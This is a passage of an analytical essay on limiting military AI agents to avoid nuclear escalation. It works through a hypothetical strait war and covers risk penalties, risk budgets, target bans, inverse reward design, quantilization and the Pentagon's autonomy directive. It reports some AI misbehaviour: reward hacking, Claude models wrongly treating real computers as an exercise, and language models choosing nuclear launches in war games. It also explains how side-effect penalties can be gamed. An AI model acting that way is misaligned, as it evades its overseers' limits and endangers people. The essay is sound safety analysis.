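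The two arguments are close, although their titles sound like opposites. Neither depends on a machine firing a nuclear weapon, and both concern how AI affects the people who can fire one. They differ mainly over what it means to start a war. If American troops had boarded the Chinese ship, killed several of its crew and set off a war, humans would have given all the orders, as Singer expects, but they would have given them because of a chatbot's mistake. Slovic and Lin's version is more useful here because it directs attention to that mistake. Singer is probably right about launch authority, but that does little to protect Velia from an agent that only commands ships and drones.

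No AI agent in command of conventional forces is publicly known to have caused nuclear danger. In the Chinese ship incident, a chatbot answered a question, and in the Iran war, AI suggested targets for people to approve. Anthropic's agents acted on their own for hours but controlled no weapons or forces.

The lack of such a case is only weak evidence that battlefield agents are safe, because hardly any are known to have had the chance to cause one. Agent Network and Ukraine's drone software both have limited roles. An incident could also stay secret for a long time. The public learned about the Chinese ship months later, and only because four people talked to CNN.

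## Setting goals and limits for military agents

Armed forces already write goals that amount to winning at the lowest cost. According to Vincent, the mission of the Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command includes "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more on the fight than the United States does. That goal is for a headquarters staffed by people, who know to avoid starting a nuclear war without being told, whereas an agent has only its orders, its training and whatever information it can reach.

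Governments change their aims during a war, and an order to win with few losses doesn't account for this. Arden's cabinet might want the strait open on the first day and, after secret talks, a ceasefire on the fifth. An admiral would get a phone call asking for a week without attacks, but the agent would keep following its old order until someone rewrote it. Arden could reduce this problem by making every order expire after, say, 48 hours unless a political leader renews it.

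The order also can't state Velia's nuclear threshold, because Velia keeps it secret. An agent can learn a lot about an enemy by trying things and watching the response, but trying to find a nuclear threshold this way risks crossing it.

Human commanders also avoid many acts that no written rule forbids. An officer would not send bombers towards Velia's capital just to draw Velian fighters away from the strait, or hit a command post during the state funeral of Velia's president. Rule-writers don't forbid such acts because they can't imagine an officer doing them. An AI agent that searches thousands of plans may consider these acts.

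### Putting a price on nuclear risk

The simplest repair is to subtract something from the agent's score for nuclear risk. In the earlier choice between holding, a steady attack and the gambit, the agent counted only its chance of opening the strait. Its new score could be

score = 100 × *s* − *L* × *n*

where *s* is the chance of success, *n* is the chance of nuclear use and *L* is the penalty. The table shows what the agent does at different penalties.

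| Penalty *L* | Hold | Steady attack | Gambit | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60 | 80 | Gambit |
| 300 | 39.7 | 58.5 | 62 | Gambit |
| 1,000 | 39 | 55 | 20 | Steady attack |
| 10,000 | 30 | 10 | −520 | Hold |

The steady attack scores higher than the gambit once the penalty for nuclear use exceeds about 364, and holding scores higher than the steady attack once it exceeds 5,000. Above 40,000, the agent would do best by not fighting at all, assuming withdrawal carried no nuclear risk. Since opening the strait is worth 100 points, a penalty of 1,000 means nuclear use is ten times as bad as winning is good. Officials may not want to approve such a number, but leaving it out has the same effect as setting the penalty to zero.

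Any penalty between 364 and 5,000 leads to the steady attack, so Arden's government doesn't need to set it precisely. But the range depends on the deadline. If an officer cuts the deadline from ten days to five, the steady attack has less time to work, and the penalty must exceed about 750 to rule out the gambit. A penalty of 500, which was enough under the ten-day deadline, would then allow the gambit.

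A bigger weakness is that the agent multiplies the penalty by its own estimate of the risk. If it wrongly rates the gambit's risk at 0.5%, the same as the steady attack's, any penalty takes the same number of points from both plans, and the gambit stays 20 points ahead. Raising the penalty above 10,000 makes the agent hold instead, so no penalty makes it choose the steady attack, which is the plan Arden wanted. Even if the agent rates the gambit's risk at 1%, it chooses the steady attack only when the penalty is between 4,000 and 5,000.

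### Caps and risk budgets

Arden could instead forbid any move with more than a 1% risk of nuclear use. The government then wouldn't have to say how bad a nuclear war would be compared with losing a strait. This limit would stop the gambit, which carries a 6% risk, if the agent made it as one move and estimated the risk correctly. But a campaign has many moves, and twenty moves with a 0.5% risk each would all be allowed. Together they would carry a risk of 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%, which is higher than the gambit's.

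A risk budget sets one limit for the whole campaign. If the moves carry risks *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₖ, and the budget is *B*, the agent must keep

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₖ) ≤ *B*

An agent with a risk budget of 1% could make two moves that each carry a 0.5% risk, and would then have to stop or ask for a larger budget. All of Arden's agents would need to share one budget, because five agents with 1% each could create a total risk of 4.9%.

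The formula gives the right total only if each *p* accounts for what has already happened. In the example of the three radars, the first strike left Velia's leader well short of launching, but the third pushed the leader past the threshold. An agent that judged every strike as if it were the first would estimate three small risks and a small total. The agent has to estimate the risk of each move given every earlier move, including those by Arden's human forces.

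A budget also gives an agent no reason to reduce nuclear risk that is already within the limit. With a 1% budget, an agent would choose a plan with a 61% chance of success and a 0.9% nuclear risk over one with a 60% chance of success and a 0.1% risk. Adding a penalty for risk within the budget fixes this. If nuclear use carried a penalty of 1,000 points, the riskier plan would lose 9 points and the safer one only 1, so the agent would choose the safer plan.

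Hard limits also become less reliable when an agent considers many plans, because they let through plans whose risk it underestimates. Suppose the agent considers 100 gambits, all too dangerous, and has a 5% chance of underestimating each one's risk enough to pass it. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is over 99%. The agent will then probably choose it, because gambits have the best chance of success. Arden could have a separate team or model, with no stake in opening the strait, estimate the chosen plan's risk again. If the second estimate's errors were unrelated to the first's, it would let through a plan that is too dangerous only about 5% of the time. In practice, both estimates would probably use the same intelligence files and share some mistakes.

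### Forbidden targets and forced pauses

A ban on attacking certain targets applies regardless of anyone's estimate of nuclear risk. Arden could list missile-warning radars, early-warning satellites, the transmitters that communicate with missile submarines and the bases that hold nuclear weapons. Engineers could also build the list into the launchers, so that they would reject the coordinates of a listed radar whatever the agent had concluded. This safeguard would help because an agent may wrongly conclude that a rule doesn't apply, as Claude models did when they decided that real computers were part of an exercise.

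Such a list has to cover effects as well as objects. An agent told not to destroy a radar could jam it or bomb the power station that supplies it, and Velia's leader would be just as unable to see an attack coming. A better rule would forbid any act that interrupts Velia's ability to detect a missile attack. It covers more, but it again requires the agent to predict consequences, so Arden would probably want both the rule and the list. Neither would protect a radar whose second role Arden doesn't know about.

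Pauses give the other side time to learn what is happening. If Velia needs six hours to assess the damage, receive a message from Arden and discuss it, then Arden could forbid a second strike on anything connected with nuclear forces for at least six hours after the first. A reassurance could then arrive between strikes, when it would help most. The military disadvantage is that Velia could use the six hours to move its launchers.

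Human approval is most useful for acts that Arden can't undo. Officers can't study every action if an agent proposes 1,000 a day, but if ten of those are irreversible and might affect nuclear forces, two officers could spend an hour together on each in a ten-hour shift. They would also need to see the whole sequence of attacks. Even an act that Arden can stop may have consequences it can't undo. Arden can switch off a jammer, for example, but Velia's leader might launch nuclear weapons while it is on.

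### Treating the order as evidence

All these limits depend on someone thinking of the danger beforehand. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a method for cases that nobody thought of in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). The agent treats its stated goal as evidence about what its designers want, instead of as a complete description. It asks what the designers must have cared about to write this goal for the situations they had in mind:

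P(true goal | stated goal) ∝ P(stated goal | true goal, practice setting) × P(true goal)

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) spells out the assumption behind the formula, which is that designers tend to choose a stated goal that produces good behaviour in the setting where they train the agent. The stated goal may be a poor guide in other settings.

Suppose Arden's agent thinks there are even odds that its government strongly wants to avoid frightening Velia or doesn't care at all. Because the practice wars contained no dual-purpose radars, officers would have written the same order in either case, so the order gives the agent no reason to change those odds. The agent then finds a dual-purpose radar. Striking it is worth 20 points if the government doesn't care and minus 300 if it does. The average is minus 140, so the agent leaves the radar alone even though no rule mentions it.

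The result changes if the practice wars did contain shared radars. Officers who cared would probably have noticed the agent attacking the radars and added a rule. If only one in 20 such officers would have missed it, the missing rule becomes evidence that the government doesn't care. The odds that it does fall to 1 to 20, the average value of the strike rises to about plus 5, and the agent attacks. More realistic practice therefore makes it more dangerous for officers to forget a rule. The 2017 method is more cautious than this averaging. Its agent plans to avoid situations in which its estimates of the true goal vary widely, so it might still spare the radar.

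The experiments are encouraging, but their settings were far from war. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the method reduced reward hacking (specification gaming) and made agents more cautious in unfamiliar situations. It also describes versions that ask the user about the cases they are least sure of. Asking would help in the strait, where an agent that avoided everything unfamiliar would hardly move. But an agent can only be unsure about things it represents. *Active Inverse Reward Design* builds goals from a fixed set of features, and if "what Velia's leader can still see" isn't among them, the agent won't ask the user how much it matters.

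### Charging for side effects

A related approach penalizes an agent for making unnecessary changes. In attainable utility preservation, which Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed in 2019, an agent loses points when an action changes its ability to achieve a range of other goals, compared with doing nothing. Breaking a vase on the way across a room would leave the agent unable to deliver the vase, so it learns to walk around it. Researchers have tested penalties of this kind mainly in small simulated worlds.

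War fits the idea badly at first sight, because breaking things is much of the job. A general penalty on change would charge the agent for every enemy ship it sank. Arden would have to choose which of Velia's abilities the agent should leave intact: detecting a missile attack, sending orders to nuclear forces and retaliating. The charge for the first could be

penalty = *M* × (warning coverage if the agent waits − warning coverage after the act)

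If *M* is 90 and each of the three radars provides a third of the coverage, the agent loses 30 points for destroying one. It would then spare a radar if destroying it raised the chance of success by only 8 points, and would look for another way past the missiles.

This has an advantage over a penalty on nuclear risk, because the agent only has to work out what a frightened leader will be able to see, rather than guess what the leader will do. But the measure has to be chosen carefully. An agent penalized for lost radar coverage could leave all three radars running and cut the cable that carries their warnings to the capital. Comparing the effects of an action with the effects of waiting is also awkward in a war. If Arden's air force is about to destroy a radar anyway, the agent could hit it first without any penalty.

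### Choosing among ordinary human plans

Eurisko's strange fleets came from searching for the best possible design. Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits how hard an agent searches. The agent starts with a base distribution, such as the plans that competent naval officers would draw up. It scores the plans, keeps the best tenth and picks one at random, giving more weight to those that officers would choose more often.

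The closed-form definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows why this limits harm. If *P*(*x*) is the probability that officers would choose plan *x*, and *q* is the share of plans the agent keeps, then it chooses *x* with probability *P*(*x*)/*q* if the plan is above the cut-off and zero if it is below. Since no plan becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before, the expected amount of any harm can't exceed 1/*q* times its level under the officers' own plans:

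expected harm under the agent ≤ expected harm under officers ÷ *q*

If *q* is one tenth, the harm can grow at most tenfold. Unlike a penalty, this bound applies even to harms that nobody thought to measure.

Suppose Arden's officers are equally likely to draw up any of 1,000 plans: 900 versions of holding, 90 steady attacks and 10 gambits. The plans' average nuclear risk is about 0.2%. An agent that picks the highest-scoring plan always chooses a gambit, with a 6% risk. A quantilizer chooses among the 90 steady attacks and 10 gambits, so its average risk is about 1% and its chance of success is 62%. The guarantee was only that the risk would stay below about 2%.

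That guarantee is weak when ordinary plans are already dangerous. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, and raises the question of where a trusted heap would come from. American naval staffs of the 1980s would have supplied many plans for hunting Soviet missile submarines. If their plans carried an average nuclear risk of 0.5%, the tenfold bound would allow a risk of 5%, nearly as high as the gambit's.

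The bound also weakens if the agent quantilizes each decision separately. Three successive choices from the best tenth can make a harmful sequence up to a thousand times as likely, so the agent would have to apply the method once, to the whole campaign. It could then struggle to adapt when Velia did something unexpected.

Researchers at Google DeepMind are sceptical for a different reason. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), they argue that making an agent optimize less strongly weakens all its planning, and they doubt that this is worthwhile. In the example, it lowers success by 18 points compared with the gambit. An armed force that expected its enemy to use a full optimizer would find that hard to accept.

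The same work is more favourable to limiting how far into the future an agent's results count towards its reward in training. The agent gets credit for a move if an overseer approves of it, and none for what the move makes possible much later. An agent trained this way has little to gain from a long scheme to frighten Velia. Experiments by Farquhar and colleagues in 2025 showed that the approach could prevent some multi-step reward hacking. However, it relies heavily on the overseer, and an officer who judges strikes one by one can miss their combined effect.

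### What instructions and settings can do

Telling a language model to be careful is easier than any of these methods. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested how much it helps. They used Rivera and colleagues' eight-nation game, starting from a calm world, with Mistral-7B playing every nation for 14 days. They chose this small model as a hard test because it had little safety training. They varied its temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, and added short instructions to its prompt. Each result is an average over ten games.

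| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| A 50-word summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Reflect on balancing objectives and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Reflect on how to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Giving the model facts about escalation barely helped. Instructing it to write privately about de-escalation before acting cut the score by more than half and ended nuclear use. Without that instruction, the nations averaged 0.08 nuclear actions each per game, or about six in total across the ten games, so the drop to zero is promising but rests on few events. Tension still rose over the two weeks under every change tested. On the last day, the score was 6.5 with the de-escalation instruction and 11.1 without it.

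Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but their results don't support a conclusion that strong. They used one small model and measured only escalation, not whether the nations achieved their objectives. A nation that did nothing for two weeks would have scored very well. Arden needs to know how much an instruction reduces its chance of success as well as how much it reduces nuclear risk. The effect of temperature also may not generalize, because a low temperature makes a model stick to its most likely choice, which is useful only if that choice is a restrained one.

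Touchent's experiments with newer models give more reason for caution. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, each model advised a nuclear power whose opponent could not retaliate, so launching always won the game. With an English prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs when its side was already winning. Telling it to write out all its analysis in English raised the rate to 93%, while telling it to do so in Japanese produced a rate of 37%. Asking a model to think more can therefore make it more aggressive, depending on what it thinks about. In the original English runs, Claude launched 8% of the time when it used moral language unprompted and 65% of the time when it didn't, though this doesn't show that the moral language caused the restraint.

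The military situation also mattered. When neither side was ahead, switching the whole prompt to Japanese cut Claude Sonnet's launch rate from 93% to 17%. When its side was losing badly, the rate fell only from 97% to 90%. In the same losing position, the switch cut Claude Opus 4.6's rate from 90% to 43%. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in more than two-thirds of runs in every language and situation. An instruction that restrains one model may have no effect on its replacement, and it may fail when the agent's side is losing and the deadline is close.

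### Rules for officers and rules for machines

Commanders have always had to limit subordinates who act out of their sight. Rules of engagement set when, where and against whom subordinates may use force, much like a list of forbidden targets. Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and intended result. It lets a subordinate abandon a plan that no longer serves that purpose, which is close to how an agent should act under inverse reward design.

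An intent for the strait might read: "Reopen the strait to shipping, and leave Velia confident that it could still retaliate against a nuclear attack." A modern language model can understand this sentence, which conveys far more than "lose few ships". But the model might not give the second half enough weight. In the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, a priority to avoid escalation did not restrain GPT-3.5. Human officers also interpret an intent through shared training and a fear of nuclear war. Yet rules for humans fail too. The crews of the American destroyers above B-59 had careful instructions, and India's initial ban on striking Pakistani air defences weakened within days.

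The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, sets the main American rules for such machines. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It doesn't require a person to approve each attack, but commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the forces start using them, and a substantial change to the algorithms or the mission requires another review. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need.

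One provision resembles a forced pause. If a weapon can't complete its attack within the time, area and other operational limits its commander intended, it must stop or ask an operator. Arden could use such a rule well by making "no loss of Velia's missile warning" one of the limits.

The directive itself never mentions escalation or nuclear weapons. It aims to prevent "unintended engagements", which are attacks on people or objects that commanders did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. Arden's commanders wanted the radar destroyed, so this definition does not cover the strike. The directive also excludes cyber tools, unarmed platforms and any system that isn't a weapon. An agent that plans a campaign and passes its choices to people or other machines could therefore fall outside the rules, even though it shapes every attack. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that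 the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. That change would at least subject a battlefield agent to review.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) of 5 June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text. The memorandum calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's behaviour to pursue a given set of objectives. Arden's agent would count as steerable, because it pursued exactly the objectives it had. More usefully, the memorandum orders standard testing methods for national security AI and plans for a dedicated test range, where evaluators could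 measure how an agent's conventional attacks look to a nuclear-armed opponent.

Outsiders will struggle to judge how well the reviews work. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about how it has applied the directive to specific weapons. A legislative provision in the ETO AGORA database of AI laws and proposals would require the department to notify Congress within 30 days of any waiver, giving the reason and expected duration.

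### When caution invites attack

The best argument against these limits is that an enemy can exploit every one of them. GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games against other models in Payne's tournament after they detected its restraint. If Velia learns that Arden will never strike a missile-warning radar, it can use those radars to guide all its anti-ship missiles. If it learns that Arden's agent has a 1% risk budget, it can move a few nuclear launchers out of their garages. Suppose this raises the agent's estimate of the steady attack's risk from 0.5% to 2%. The agent then falls back to holding, and its chance of opening the strait drops from 60% to 40%.

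Deterrence also requires some risk, as Schelling argued in describing threats that leave something to chance. If Arden could promise that its forces would never create a nuclear risk, Velia would have one less reason to back down. The directive on autonomous weapons addresses a similar problem. It states that minimizing failures "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

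Some limits are easier for an enemy to exploit than others. With a risk budget, Velia can push the agent over the limit by bluffing. A penalty has a more gradual effect. At 1,000 points, the steady attack still scores 40 after the launchers appear, against at most 39 for holding, so the agent keeps attacking. A ban on certain targets stays the same whether Velia's launchers are in their garages or on the road, so Velia can't change it with nuclear threats. Velia can use the ban to protect more of its war effort, but only by tying that effort to equipment it badly wants to keep safe. Arden could publish the ban, so that Velia would know a damaged radar was probably a mistake, and keep the size of its risk budget secret.

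The agent's response to reaching a limit matters even more. If it retreats automatically, Velia gains by pushing it to that limit. If it holds its position and refers the decision to Arden's president, Velia can't count on a retreat, because the president may decide to go on. Deterrence then depends, as it did before anyone built the agent, on political leaders who can choose to run a nuclear risk and explain what would end it. This also answers Schelling's point without building an agent to add danger, since a war between two nuclear powers is already dangerous enough.

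Adversaries can also exploit reckless systems. In a letter about the hurried rewrite of the directive, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the Pentagon that foreign adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded systems to trigger incidents. A third country that wanted Arden and Velia to destroy each other could provoke an agent without limits much more easily than one with them.

This does not fully answer the objection. Asking the president takes time, and Velia may use that time to sink Arden's ships. Arden's officers would see those losses at once, but they could not see whether the pause had prevented a nuclear war. After a few such days, they would have strong reasons to ask for a larger budget or a shorter pause, especially if the enemy's agents had no limits. Arden could make those changes harder by requiring approval from the political leaders who set the limits, but the losses would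 put pressure on those leaders too.
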